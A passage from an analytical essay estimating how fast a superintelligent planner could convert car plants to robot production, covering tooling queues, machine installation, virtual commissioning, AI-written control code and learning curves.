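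Machine tools have the same weakness. A mill needs a heavy iron bed, a spindle, precision screws, guideways and a control unit, and many of the expensive components fit only one model. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Customization-Responsiveness Squeeze*, building a machine typically takes 10 to 15 weeks longer than customers are willing to wait. Builders therefore have to start machines before anyone orders them, and lose money if they guess the wrong model. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives lead times of a few weeks for standard machinery and more than a year for specialised items.

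As with the gear makers, a planner could save weeks by telling the builders what to start, provided they trusted the forecast or someone paid them in advance.

### How much of a lead time is work

Consultants measure this with value-stream mapping. They follow a job through the shop, record when someone is changing the product and when it is standing still, and divide the time spent changing it by the total. MoldMaking Technology's *Lean Manufacturing in the Moldmaking Business* puts this share at about 1% in mouldmaking. Purdue University's *Value Stream Insights for Local Manufacturers* repeats a claim from a Six Sigma training website that the share is less than 5% in most such maps.

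These percentages greatly overstate the possible speedup because they leave out necessary steps that do not change the product, such as setting up a machine or measuring a part. In the example above, cutters remove metal for about 52 of the 5,040 hours between order and delivery, which is also 1%. But nobody could deliver the die in 52 hours, because the iron has to cool and the toolmakers have to stamp trial panels.

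Lead times before and after a reorganisation are better evidence. *The Art Of Slashing Lead Times* describes Pointe Precision, a machining company that adopted quick response manufacturing, a method Rajan Suri developed at the University of Wisconsin–Madison for shops with varied or custom work. Lead times fell by 75%, a fourfold speedup, in the area where the company had taken the method furthest. Other areas presumably gained less.

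The Center for Automotive Research's *A Collaborative Business Model for the Tool and Die Industry* (2002) draws on a comparison of two Japanese die shops with four American ones. It concludes that foreign competitors could make dies in about half the time and at a third of the cost, and attributes the gap to more efficient shops, simpler parts and closer work with customers. So ordinary managers have made some shops two to four times faster than others. A planner would have to start from the best of these shops, which have already cut much of the waiting.

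Disagreements between companies cause some of the remaining delay. The Fabricator describes a job in which a customer insists on a part that the toolmaker says nobody can stamp as drawn. By the time the customer gives in, engineering has used 65% of the time allotted for designing and building the die, and the acceptable part arrives six weeks late. A planner that both sides trusted could settle such a dispute in an afternoon.

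### Why busy shops have long queues

The mathematician John Kingman published an approximation in 1961 for how long jobs wait at a busy machine:

wait ≈ (ρ/(1 − ρ)) × ((ca² + cs²)/2) × job time

Here ρ is the fraction of time the machine is busy, ca is the standard deviation of the gaps between orders divided by the average gap, and cs is the same ratio for job lengths. If orders came at regular intervals and all took equally long, ca and cs would be zero and no job would wait. With ordinary variability, ca² and cs² are both about 1, and a 10-day job waits as follows.

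| How busy the machine is | Wait with ordinary variability | Wait if both squared terms are halved |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 days | 5 days |
| 70% | 23 days | 12 days |
| 80% | 40 days | 20 days |
| 90% | 90 days | 45 days |
| 95% | 190 days | 95 days |

The waits grow so steeply because a machine that is 90% busy has only a tenth of its time free to catch up after several large orders arrive together.

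Die shops often run at the utilization levels where waits in this table rise steeply. Harbour Results (2018), a consultancy that surveys toolmakers, found that the average die builder was using 90% of its machining capacity and the upper quartile 105%. The survey measured capacity against each shop's normal hours, so a figure above 100% implies overtime. A year later, Fabricating & Metalworking's *Record Low Sourcing Levels Challenge Tool and Die Industry* (2019) reported that mould shops were down to 74%, at which a 10-day job would wait 28 days. FRED's *Capacity Utilization* gives the latest official figure for American fabricated metal products as 76.4% in January 2026. That category includes general machine shops but not specialist die makers, so it is only a rough guide to how busy die makers are.

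A planner could shorten the average wait without buying any machines. In 2017 the largest tool shops were running at 95% of capacity while others had spare capacity, according to Fabricating & Metalworking's *Automotive Tooling Sector Experiences Small Dip* (2017). Suppose two shops are the same size, but one is busy 95% of the time and the other 70%. A 10-day job waits 119 days on average. If the planner moves work between them until both are busy 82.5% of the time, the average wait falls to 47 days.

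Sharing one queue helps even more. Kingman's formula describes a single machine with its own line of orders. If five identical mills took jobs from one line, each could be 90% busy and a 10-day job would wait only about 15 days. This works only if every mill can do every job. A 15-tonne casting fits on few machines and is expensive to move between shops, so large dies would gain less than small parts.

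Another option is to run the machines unattended at night. Suppose a mill works 16 hours a day and is busy 90% of that time. If it also runs for the other 8 hours, the same orders keep it only 60% busy. The 10-day job then takes 6.7 days, and its wait falls from 90 days to 10. Equipping the mill with an automatic tool changer and sensors might cost $200,000. Buying the same extra capacity would cost $1.5 million, which is half the price of a new mill. (These prices are assumptions.) The main risk is that a cutter breaks during the night and ruins a casting that took six weeks to arrive. Once the mills are faster, dies also start to wait for the tryout presses and the people who fit them.

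### One plant or every plant

A planner converting a single plant can also get that plant's orders moved to the front of the queue. Suppose a mill is busy 90% of the time, its jobs average 10 days, and whenever it finishes a job it takes any waiting priority order next. With ordinary variability, the waits are as follows.

| Share of orders with priority | Wait for priority orders | Wait for the others | Average wait |
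|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90 days | 90 days |
| 10% | 10 days | 99 days | 90 days |
| 50% | 16 days | 164 days | 90 days |
| 90% | 47 days | 474 days | 90 days |
| All | 90 days | – | 90 days |

When a tenth of the orders have priority, those orders arrive 80 days sooner and the others only 9 days later. A company could probably get priority by paying a modest premium. When half the orders have priority, the others wait nearly twice as long as before, and if every order has priority, the wait is 90 days again. Priority could make one conversion much faster, but it would not help the average plant if the whole car industry converted at once.

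A large wave of conversions would make matters worse, because it would bring in more work than the shops could do. EV Design & Manufacturing reported a Harbour Results forecast that North American spending on vehicle tooling would rise from $5.7 billion in 2022 to $8.3 billion in 2025. If the shops could handle $10 billion a year at full load, and conversions doubled the 2025 figure to $16.6 billion, the backlog would grow by $6.6 billion a year. After 12 months, a customer ordering a die would wait about eight months for work to start, however well the planner arranged the queue.

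How much spare capacity tool shops have depends on when the surge in orders comes. In 2002 most toolmakers believed that the industry had 30 to 50% too much capacity, according to the Center for Automotive Research. A later recession put a third of North American toolmakers out of business, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner. The firm cites another Harbour study, which forecast that the industry would be $6 billion short of tooling capacity within five years.

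Shops can also get more out of the resources they have. One North American toolmaker raised its capacity by half between the early 1990s and 2002 without adding any. If every shop could do that, $10 billion of capacity would become $15 billion, still short of the $16.6 billion in the example. To close the gap, the planner would need more mills, presses and foundries, which machine builders would have to make first. Shortages of machine tools delayed conversions in the Second World War for the same reason. A planner in charge of many plants might do best to convert some of them to making machine tools first, although this would postpone the first robots.

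### Backlogs in Binder's growth model

Equipment delays have a modest effect in Binder's model. With an average delay of six months for buildings, the growth rates in *The AI Industrial Explosion* imply a doubling time of 12.6 months if equipment takes about five weeks to become useful, and 14.3 months if it takes half a year.

These delays leave out the time orders spend in the backlog, so a large power transformer counts as three months even though buyers wait years for one. Binder also assumes that advanced AI would make most production cycles about three times shorter, but that concrete and furnace linings would take as long to cure as they do now.

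Leaving out the backlog makes sense for a steadily growing economy. An order waiting in a backlog ties up no copper or steel, and a transformer factory makes just as many transformers a month with a long order book as with a short one. A planner who knows what the economy will need in two years can order it now, and it will arrive on time.

A growth model should, however, count the time parts wait between production steps, because a casting in line for a mill has already used up iron and a foundry's time. This wait could be long, since Binder's faster scenarios keep machines busy day and night, and Kingman's formula gives the longest queues when machines are busiest. A planner would have to smooth the flow of work very well to avoid these queues.

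The method works poorly for a first wave of conversions, because nobody will have ordered the tooling two years ahead and toolmakers' capacity will still match the old demand for cars. Their backlog then shows how much capacity is missing. Binder accounts for this shortage separately, by having the first doubling take several years. Using the steady-growth calculation's three-month figure for a transformer in a 2028 forecast would mean assuming that the shortage has already ended. For the first plants, a better starting point is the quoted lead time, minus whatever time the planner can save through priority, spare capacity or substitutes.

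### How BYD made its own mask machines

A company can avoid the queue by making the equipment itself. In late January 2020, as Covid-19 spread through China, the electric carmaker BYD decided to produce face masks but could not get the machines quickly enough. Its chairman set up a task force that included more than 3,000 engineers, and they designed and built their own.

Accounts differ on how long BYD took to build its mask machines. BYD (2020) says it developed and made the equipment in 7 days, when a mask machine would normally take 15 to 30. Xinhua's *Chinese car maker BYD starts engine on mask production* (2020) reports three days for more than 400 drawings and another seven to build the machines, compared with a usual 40 days. Song's *EV maker BYD's daily output of face masks reaches 10 million units* reports the chairman as saying that the first line took more than ten days from the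 design stage. If ten days is about right, BYD was between 1.5 and 4 times faster than normal, depending on which normal time is used.

Another carmaker, SAIC-GM-Wuling, finished designing its mask-making machine in 24 hours and had the first one in 76, according to Zhang (2020) in *Impressive adaption amid epidemic unveils automaker's secret of success*. Zhang gives the usual time as 10 days, while Yicai Global's *China's Most Popular Carmaker Comes Up With Machine to Make Face Masks* gives it as up to 20. The company therefore built the machine about three times as fast as usual by Zhang's figure, or up to six times as fast by Yicai Global's.

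By mid-March, BYD was building five to ten copies of its machine a day, and it reached 5 million masks a day 24 days into the project, according to *How a carmaker became a maskmaker* (Zheng and Pei, 2020). It eventually had 1,800 lines and could make 100 million masks a day.

BYD had unusual advantages. It made 90% of each line's 1,300 or so parts, such as gears, chains and rollers, in its own workshops, which could work more precisely than the job required. These workshops probably had spare capacity, since the Spring Festival and the epidemic had interrupted normal production. BYD also had dust-free rooms where it had been assembling smartphones. It still depended on outside suppliers for electronics. All its mask lines used controllers from OMRON, a Japanese automation company. OMRON had to deliver large orders within three to five days, and it found substitutes when components ran out.

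A mask machine is much easier to make than a car die. It pulls, folds, cuts and joins soft fabric, so the forces are small and the parts are light enough to cut on ordinary machines, with no 15-tonne castings to cool. Other companies already made such machines, so the engineers knew the basic design worked. If a fold was slightly wrong, they could adjust a roller and see the result in the next few masks, whereas a toolmaker correcting a die may have to take it out of the press and cut it again. BYD's ten days are good evidence of what a company can do with its own idle workshops and plenty of engineers, but little evidence of how fast anyone could make a set of body dies.

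In the rest of the industry, machine prices rose because everyone ordered at once. About 3,000 Chinese companies began setting up mask lines, and the price of an automatic mask machine rose from about 150,000 yuan ($21,000) before the epidemic to several hundred thousand yuan or even millions, according to Yicai Global's *Mask machines turn from treasure to trash as Covid-19 slows*.

By March, the shortage had spread from mask machines to melt-blown fabric, the layer of very fine fibres that filters the air (KPBS (2020)). Only specialised equipment can make it. One factory in Nantong was getting about ten calls a day from South Korea and said it could not spare a kilogram (Caixin, *China's Face Mask Makers Deluged With Overseas Orders They Cannot Fill* (2020)). Some machine builders offered melt-blown equipment within a month for less than a million yuan, a tenth of the price of a good machine.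 Industry insiders quoted in Caixin's *Shoddy Machinery for Making Key Face Mask Component Emerges in Eastern China* (2020) called these machines shoddy.

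## Installing the equipment and debugging the line

The hypothetical schedule allows 12 weeks for crews to install the new machines and 16 weeks to debug the line and ramp up production. It assumes that crews remove the old line and prepare the floor during the 36 weeks toolmakers spend on the equipment, so this work does not delay the project. A company that keeps the old line running until the new machines are ready earns more from it, but must then remove it and prepare the floor before installation, which lengthens the project.

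### Clearing the building and placing the machines

Electricians begin the removal by cutting the power and locking the switches so nobody can turn them back on. Other crews drain the oil and coolant, unbolt the machines and haul them away, which took Tesla 46 days at Fremont.

Engineers then check how much weight the floor can carry. Workers can usually mount a one-tonne robot arm on the existing slab with bolts glued into drilled holes. A large stamping press often needs a pit and a thick foundation, so a product with few stamped parts also reduces building work. Meanwhile, electricians and pipefitters extend the power, compressed air and cooling water lines.

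Riggers, who specialise in moving heavy machinery, lift each machine into place. Fitters level it, measure its position with a laser and shift it until it lines up with the machines next to it. They then pour grout, a runny mortar, under the base to spread the weight evenly. Once electricians have connected the power and data cables, safety engineers test the guards and emergency stops. In many places an official has to approve the electrical work before the plant can switch the machine on.

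| Step (invented figures) | Weeks with one shift a day | Weeks round the clock | Weeks with prefabrication and no waiting for permits as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the old line | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Floor repairs and foundations | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Moving machines into place | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Aligning and grouting | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Connecting power, air and data | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Safety checks and permission to start | 2 | 2 | 1 |
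| Total | 23 | 12 | 8 |

Moving, aligning, connecting and checking the machines takes 12 weeks in the hypothetical schedule. Working around the clock cuts this to 6 weeks, and the other measures cut it to 4. Ordinary managers can already order night and weekend shifts if they can find about four times as many workers, so the gain from a superintelligent planner is mainly the last 2 weeks saved.

### What limits installation

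Crews get in each other's way because riggers, pipefitters, electricians and safety engineers need the same floor space, usually in that order. Suppose a plant has z zones, k trades pass through each zone one after another, each trade has c crews, and a crew needs time t per zone. Then

installation time = (z/c + k − 1) × t

If four trades each need a week in each of 12 zones, installation takes 15 weeks with one crew per trade and 9 weeks with two. Even with twelve crews per trade it takes 4 weeks, because the trades have to follow one another in each zone.

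A planner could finish sooner with the same people by dividing the plant into smaller zones. With 120 zones that each took half a working day, two crews per trade would finish in 6.3 weeks instead of 9. This would require 360 handovers between trades instead of 36, and a late crew would quickly hold up the next one. A human site manager would struggle to coordinate that, but an AI that instructs every worker by phone, as in *AI 2027*, might manage it.

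Running the crane for more hours each day can greatly shorten the installation of heavy machines. If 40 large machines each occupy the crane for three hours, moving them takes 120 hours, which is three weeks of single shifts or five days round the clock. A second crane would help only if the two could work without blocking each other. Machines that arrive in large, finished modules need fewer lifts, but the crane and floor must be able to bear the heavier loads, and the doors must be wide and tall enough to let them through.

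Night shifts do nothing for concrete, which hardens at night anyway. Engineers normally design for the strength that concrete reaches after 28 days, and it gets to roughly two-thirds of this in the first week. Builders estimate its progress with a quantity called maturity:

maturity = (temperature − T₀) × time

T₀ is the temperature at which hardening stops, about −10 °C. A week at 20 °C gives 210 degree-days, which concrete at 50 °C reaches in three and a half days. Heating concrete above about 70 °C can damage it. The quick-setting concrete mentioned earlier can carry a load within hours, and builders can also cast foundation blocks elsewhere while the old line is running. Curing is therefore a firm limit only if a company insists on ordinary concrete.

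Electrical equipment can cause much longer delays. Companies wait years for a large transformer, and night shifts and waived permits don't shorten that wait. Converting a car plant avoids much of this problem because the building already has a strong power supply. A thousand robot arms that use 2 kilowatts each on average need 2 megawatts, and closing a paint shop may free more than that. Builders can also assemble and test switchgear in steel containers off site, which leaves only the main cables to connect.

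Waiving approvals saves the time spent waiting for an inspector, but the plant still has to test its equipment. Checking 100 emergency stops at 15 minutes each takes 25 hours. Skipping these tests would be unwise, since one electrical fire could cause a longer delay than all the inspections. An inspector who stayed on site and approved each zone as it was finished would save nearly as much time as a waiver.

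### Starting the line

Most machines on the line have a programmable logic controller, or PLC, an industrial computer that reads the sensors many times a second and switches motors and valves in response. Engineers start by checking its connections. One person blocks a light barrier or presses a switch while another confirms that the right signal changes on the screen. At three minutes per signal, checking a line with 1,000 signals takes 50 hours for one pair, or 10 hours for five pairs.

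Engineers next adjust the motors and sensors and correct the positions the robot arms move to. They run each machine slowly on its own, then do a dry run of the whole line without parts. Finally, they feed in real parts, a few at first, until the line produces a unit the company can sell.

Engineers usually discover faults in the hardware or controls only when they first run the complete machine, according to Silicon Saxony's *Saxon machine manufacturers often do not yet take advantage of virtual commissioning*. In virtual commissioning, they test the real control software against a simulated machine before installing the real machine. The table shows which faults they might find this way.

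| Fault | Example | Can engineers find it in a simulation? |
|---|---|---|
| Logic error | Two machines each wait for the other to move first | Usually |
| Wrong connection | The program reads the wrong sensor, or an electrician swaps two cables | The program error, but not the swapped cables |
| Sensor fault | Dust blocks a light barrier | No, but they can test how the program reacts |
| Timing between machines | A lift rises before the gripper has closed | Yes, if the simulation includes slow grippers |
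| Part variation | A gear at the edge of its tolerance jams in its housing | Rarely |
| Mechanical fault | A bracket bends under load | Only if the simulation includes its stiffness |

*PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that tells a gripper to close, waits for a fixed time and then raises the lift. If the gripper closes more slowly than the programmer expected, the lift leaves the part behind. The program should instead wait for a sensor to confirm that the gripper is holding the part.

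Simulations can also get timing wrong. On a conveyor moving at half a metre a second, a part 20 mm long blocks a light barrier for 40 milliseconds, long enough to be detected by a PLC that reads its sensors every 10 milliseconds. A simulation that updates every 100 milliseconds moves the part 50 mm at a time, so the part may skip the light barrier. *Methoden für die virtuelle Inbetriebnahme automatisierter Produktionssysteme* (Wünsch, 2008), a doctoral thesis from Munich, warned that most simulation software of the time updated too slowly. When a test failed, engineers could not tell whether the fault was in the program or the simulation.

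People are even harder to simulate. For the battery-pack cell described earlier, Malik and Brem recorded a worker's movements with a motion-sensing camera and put them into the digital twin. They still logged eight waits of more than 20 seconds during the 30 real assemblies.

### An experiment with sixty programmers

A company can't measure how much time virtual commissioning saves on an ordinary project, because it doesn't do the same project both with and without it. In *Nutzen der virtuellen Inbetriebnahme*, Zäh, Wünsch and colleagues (2006) therefore gave two groups of control programmers the same machine, a can press with 10 actuators and 17 sensors. Each group had 30 people, according to Wünsch. The participants had to write the control program and then get the real press working, and one group could test its programs on a simulated press first. The task took about two and a half hours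 on average.

When the programmers moved to the real press, the simulation group's software met 84% of the requirements, compared with 37% for the other group. The simulation group needed about 75% less time on the real machine, a fourfold speedup, but its total time was only about 15% shorter, a speedup of 1.18.

The two results differ because the programmers with a simulation did much of their debugging at the desk. If the programmers without one spent 75 minutes writing and 75 minutes at the press, the group with a simulation would have spent about 19 minutes at the press and 109 at the desk. This shift is valuable in a factory conversion because programmers can do the desk work while toolmakers are still building the equipment.

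The experiment did not count the time to build the simulation, because participants received it ready-made. A can press is also far simpler than a production line. Wünsch gives figures for three industrial projects in which engineers had to build their own models.

| Project | Building the simulation | Testing with it | Time saved on the real equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine tool | About 8 weeks | Not given | About 3 weeks |
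| Conveyor system in a brickworks | 80 person-days | 50 person-days | About 2 weeks |
| Station that lowers finished cars onto a moving belt | 48 person-days | 25 person-days | At most 25 person-days, or about 5 weeks |

The preparation took more working time than it saved in all three projects, but it could still pay off because idle equipment is expensive. For the machine tool, a day of lost production cost about ten times as much as a day of virtual commissioning. Wünsch also expected later models to take less work, since engineers could reuse parts of the earlier ones. The savings are estimates, for the same reason that led to the experiment.

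In a Siemens customer story, the machine builder PIA Automation makes a larger claim, that virtual commissioning and cycle-time optimisation cut a customer's plant downtime from nine weeks to three. Siemens sells the software, and the figure covers only the shutdown.

### What remained to fix in the brickworks

The brickworks gives the best indication of what a better programmer could add. Its conveyors carried over 10,000 bricks on 1,000 pallets, and the controller had about 1,000 inputs and outputs. In the simulation, engineers found swapped switches, wrong addresses and motors that had no speed setting. The commissioning engineer still had to change the program on site, but could make 85% of those changes just by reading the code. Reading it beforehand would have saved about four more days.

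Faults that had already appeared in the simulation accounted for 13% of the changes on site. The office programmers had failed to fix them properly because they lacked experience with the real equipment. Wünsch concluded that the engineer who would start up the real plant should also run the virtual tests. A planner that had studied thousands of earlier start-ups could bring such experience to every project.

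Another 13% of the changes depended on the bricks themselves, so engineers could make them only on site, and 7% followed from mechanical changes made there. These are percentages of the number of changes, not the hours spent on them, and a mechanical change that needs a new part may take longer than twenty corrections to the program.

### AI that builds the simulation

If AI could build the simulation, it might eliminate almost all of the 80 person-days of modelling in the brickworks. *Multi-Agent Framework Leveraging Knowledge Graphs for Virtual Commissioning Models* (Diekmann, Nitzler and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of part of this job, led by Siemens researchers, on a small laboratory production line. The software extracts about 52,000 elements from the control program and 3,400 from the mechanical model, and stores them in a database that records how they connect. Several AI agents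 based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, then search it.

Diekmann and colleagues gave the system 16 queries and ran each ten times. Nine were questions about how the line worked, such as which sensor detects an empty magazine. Three were requests for scripts to add a component to the simulation, and four were questions about which simulated component matched a variable in the control program. The system's agents scored 94.8% overall, compared with 49.0% for a single agent with the same database and zero for GPT-4o without it. All 30 runs of the script queries produced code that worked without correction. The average time per query ranged from 15 to 105 seconds.

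These are useful parts of the work, but the system did not build a complete simulation. It can create a component only if someone has written a template for that type, and an expert still has to check the result. Diekmann and colleagues did not measure how much engineering or commissioning time it saves.

Newer AI can build complete models of how parts flow through a production system. In *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira, 2026), an AI agent was asked to simulate 18 systems, from single machines to production lines described in published work. It built valid models in 93 of 108 attempts, in about two minutes each. A year earlier, a panel of experts had expected this ability to take one to two decades. Such models predict output and queues but don't test the signals between a controller and its machine.

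All 15 failed models ran normally but gave wrong answers, and comparing them with reference models was the only way to find them all. Human experts make such mistakes too. When an agent rebuilt a published model of a welding workshop, comparing the two models exposed an error in the original, and they agreed to within 1% once it was corrected. A planner could build several models independently and investigate wherever they disagree, although this would not catch an error in the drawings they all rely on.

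### AI that writes the control program

Kersting and Benndorf (2026) write in *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* that control programming is still largely manual. Their assistant reads documents about the specific plant and helps with programming, but an engineer stays in charge of every step that affects real equipment.

Kim and colleagues tested how well AI can write such programs unaided. They gave six language models 100 tasks and ran each program on a simulated plant under several conditions, such as slower devices or different starting positions. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 84% of the easy cases, where a program controls one basic function, and did equally well when several functions had to work together on a single job. It succeeded in only 24.5% of the hard cases, where independent jobs shared equipment. GPT-4o succeeded in about 9% of the easy cases and none of the hard ones.

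The results understate what AI can do now, because the study gave the models one attempt at each program, with no chance to test or revise it, and did not include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra. But they do show that a program can look correct and still fail. In 37% of the cases where GPT-5.5's program passed a basic check of its format and signals, it then failed or broke a safety rule.

Automatic checks on AI-written control code have had mixed results. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira cite earlier work in which a syntax checker, a compiler and a logic checker raised the code's success rate from 47% to 72%. *SemaPLC* (2026) describes an agent that compiles its program, runs it on a live controller and reports the task as incomplete if the checks still fail. Kim and colleagues adapted this system and three similar ones to their simulated plant and found no consistent improvement over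 GPT-5.5 alone.

In one failure, an AI wrote a program to place a part on a receiver. The program held the part until the receiver confirmed having it, but the receiver could confirm that only after the part was released. The AI's own checks contained the same misunderstanding, so the program passed them and then stalled indefinitely. Running the program in a simulated plant exposes this mistake on the first run.

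*When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) draws on research on robots, laboratories and industrial controllers, and concludes more broadly that programs are becoming easy to write while reliable evidence about what they do in the physical world is still hard to get. Even judging whether a robot has completed a task can be difficult. On one test, the best of 13 AI systems that judged robots' work from images had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would score 0.5. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) similarly describes agents that can adjust a simulation on their own, while experiments on physical hardware remain slow and need a lot of setup.

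### Could a superintelligent programmer almost eliminate debugging?

Software errors probably cause more than half of the delay in debugging. Wünsch cites a 1997 report by Germany's machine tool association, which found that electrical and control equipment took up to 90% of commissioning time, and that software errors accounted for up to 70% of this, or up to 63% of the total. If a superintelligent programmer eliminated all the time lost to software errors, commissioning would be up to 2.7 times as fast.

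Suppose 10 of the 16 weeks for debugging and ramp-up in the hypothetical schedule come before the first saleable unit. Error-free software would cut those 10 weeks to 3.7. Both percentages are old, upper estimates. Machines now contain more software, which would raise software's share of the time, but companies that use virtual commissioning have already removed some of these errors.

A superintelligent programmer could also shorten the remaining weeks, because engineers spend part of them working out what is wrong. Suppose a gripper drops one gear in 20. People might need two days to discover that it drops only oily gears, while an AI that compared every drop with the camera images might find this in minutes. Someone would still have to fit a better rubber pad, which might take a day to arrive. The line would then have to handle 59 gears without dropping one to show, with 95% confidence,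 that the drop rate had fallen below one in 20. At one gear a minute, this would take about an hour.

Software can sometimes make a mechanical repair unnecessary. If a fixture is 2 mm out of place, a robot with a camera can adjust its aim. A program can also make a gripper retry a failed grasp. Such fixes may slow the line, but they let it start earlier. If better diagnosis and fixes like these halved the remaining 3.7 weeks, the line would produce its first saleable unit after less than two weeks of debugging, more than five times faster than before.

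Rare faults would take longer to find. If a jam happens once in 1,000 units, the line must make about 3,000 units to have a 95% chance of the jam appearing at least once. If each unit takes ten minutes, that requires three weeks of continuous running, and fixing one fault may expose another further down the line. The company can sell its first robots before it has found every fault, so much of this trial time falls in the ramp-up.

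## Training workers and reaching full output

The hypothetical schedule leaves about six weeks to ramp up production after the first saleable unit. This is optimistic for an unfamiliar product, since Tesla took 11 months to reach its first major production target for the Model 3 car.

Ramp-up is slow partly because small stoppages add up. Suppose a line has 100 stations in a row with no buffer of parts between them, and each station stops once in every eight hours of running. The line stops after every 4.8 minutes of running, on average. If each stop lasts five minutes, the line runs only 49% of the time. Halving the length of the stops raises this to 66%, while making them ten times rarer instead raises it to 91%. Technicians can shorten the stops, but making them rarer usually means finding out why they happen and changing the equipment.

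### Who needs training, and for how long

The training times below are based on the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Outlook Handbook*, except the time to learn one station, which is a rough estimate.

| Group | Work during ramp-up | Usual training |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly workers | Repeating a short set of tasks | Days to learn one station, and 1 to 12 months to become fully competent |
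| Maintenance technicians | Finding and repairing faults in the machines | More than a year on the job |
| Toolmakers | Correcting dies, moulds and fixtures | An apprenticeship of four or five years |

Assembly workers are unlikely to delay a conversion, because they can practise on prototypes while toolmakers build the equipment. Technicians have less chance to practise before the machines arrive, but those at a converted car plant already understand robot arms, conveyors and controllers, so they need to learn only what is new.

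A shortage of toolmakers would be much harder to fix. A planner can't train thousands of them in a few months, but it could divide their work. An AI watching through a camera could tell a less experienced person which surface to grind and by how much, leaving the final polishing to the toolmakers. It could also show trainees recordings of the best workers. *Tacit knowledge transfer and spillover learning in ramp-ups* reports a laboratory experiment in which watching and imitating others helped people learn new tasks when one ramp-up followed another.

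### What a car plant learned

Levitt, List and Syverson (2013), in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, used a major carmaker's records of defects at hundreds of separate operations in an assembly plant, covering nearly 200,000 cars built in one production year. Defects per car fell by about 70% in the first eight weeks.

The plant kept most of this knowledge by changing its equipment and procedures, rather than relying on workers to retain it. When a second shift started some weeks after the first, its defect rate began at about the level the first shift had reached. Operations that caused many defects on one shift also tended to cause many on the other, and absences raised defects only slightly. The workers still mattered because they noticed many of the problems.

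This is encouraging for a planner that runs many factories. If a fixture at one plant turns out to hold a gear slightly crooked, the planner can correct the same fixture at every plant that day. The finding also means that replacing experienced workers with newcomers might hurt production less than their years of service suggest. But the plant studied was making cars, which its managers and engineers already understood well. Managers and engineers at a car plant making its first robots would have less knowledge to build on.

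### Experiments use up production time

Engineers learn faster if they run experiments, such as trying three gripping pressures and counting the dropped parts, but the line makes fewer units for sale in the meantime. Terwiesch and Bohn model this tradeoff in *Learning and Process Improvement during Production Ramp-Up*. High prices early in a product's life make each lost unit expensive, but early learning is also worth more, because it improves every later unit.

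Suppose a line can start 1,000 robots a week and 60% of them are good enough to sell. Engineers use a fifth of its capacity for experiments over four weeks, which reduces output by 480 saleable robots. If the experiments raise the saleable share to 80%, the line then makes 200 more saleable robots a week and recovers the loss in 2.4 weeks. A planner that chose its experiments well enough to finish in one week would lose only 120 saleable robots and get the improvement three weeks sooner.

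Running the line faster doesn't always help, because it tends to cause more defects, an effect Terwiesch and Bohn also account for. For example, a line that starts 1,000 robots a week at 80% yield gains almost nothing by starting 1,200 if the yield falls to 67%, and the company has to scrap or repair nearly 200 more robots a week.

An intelligent planner might also try to improve the process too often. Terwiesch and Xu (2004), in *The Copy-Exactly Ramp-Up Strategy*, distinguish learning to run a process from changing the process itself. A change may be better in the long run, but it makes some of what the plant has learned obsolete. They find that a company can do best by postponing changes during ramp-up, even when the changes themselves cost nothing. Good simulations would weaken the argument for waiting by letting the planner predict what each change would disturb.

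### How a learning curve works

A learning curve shows how the cost or labour needed for each unit falls as total production grows. In the usual form, every doubling of the total reduces it by the same percentage:

hours for unit n = a × n^(−b)

Here *a* is the number of hours the first unit takes, and *b* sets how fast the hours fall. If each doubling of cumulative output cuts the hours per unit by 20%, *b* is 0.322. At that rate, if the thousandth robot takes 50 hours to assemble, the two-thousandth takes 40 and the four-thousandth takes 32.

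At this rate, halving the hours takes about three doublings, the same number that Forethought lists for halving costs in the economy as a whole. For hardware industries, Forethought lists 1 to 2.5 doublings. ARK Invest estimates one doubling for robots but doesn't provide the raw data.

Experience accounts for only part of these gains. Jovanovic (1995) notes that they range from a few per cent for some individual tasks to tenfold for group work such as assembling airframes, and that much of the apparent learning comes from heavy early spending on training and extra engineers. A superintelligence could supply almost unlimited engineering advice from the first day, so some of the improvement that normally takes months might come before the plant had made many units.

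### Learning ten times more from each unit

One guess is that a superintelligence would learn ten times as much from each unit as people do. If so, its thousandth robot would take as many hours to build as the ten-thousandth built under human management.

| Robot number | Hours with human learning | Hours if each robot teaches ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 24 |
| 10,000 | 24 | 11 |
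| 100,000 | 11 | 5.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4 | 2.6 |

The planner roughly halves the hours at every point, which is a large gain but well short of tenfold.

How much time this saves depends on what limits production. With a fixed workforce and plenty of parts, the plant would reach any given number of hours per robot in a tenth of the time. Suppose instead that suppliers can expand only fast enough for the total number of robots made to double every four weeks. Growing from 100 robots to 100,000 then takes 40 weeks. If the planner learns as much from 10,000 robots as people learn from 100,000, it reaches the same hours per robot in 27 weeks, which is only 1.5 times faster. Most of the robots in a fast ramp-up are made near the end, so needing fewer of them doesn't save much time.

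Some people expect a superintelligence to have a steeper learning curve as well as a one-off gain, so that its advantage would keep growing. If its b were twice as large as people's, and both curves started from the same first unit, its 10th unit would match their 100th and its 1,000th would match their millionth. This might happen because people reach a point where more experience no longer helps them, while the superintelligence keeps improving. It might also happen because the superintelligence can calculate answers that people find only by trial and error. Modern engineers, for example, can design a rope bridge that holds on the first attempt, whereas builders without their physics might have failed many times first. This argument is strongest for problems that depend on known physics and weakest for those, like the wear in Optimus's hands, that depend on measurements nobody has made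 yet.

Rare faults limit even a perfect learner. If a fault affects one robot in 10,000, the plant has to make about 30,000 robots for a 95% chance that the fault appears at least once. This takes 300 days at 100 robots a day, but 11 days at a million a year, or about 2,700 a day. The fault is therefore likely to appear only after production has grown.

A planner could still deal with such a fault much sooner than people would. Suppose engineers need to see it five times before they recognise the cause, which takes 50,000 robots on average. A planner that recognised it the first time would need 10,000. It could also look for warning signs. If workers press a bearing into every joint and a sensor records the force, a few hundred readings may show that the force occasionally comes close to the level that cracks the housing. These readings would not reveal a fault with an unrelated cause, such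 as one contaminated batch of grease. Sharing data would help with both kinds of fault, because fifty plants making the same robot would together reach 30,000 units fifty times sooner than one plant.

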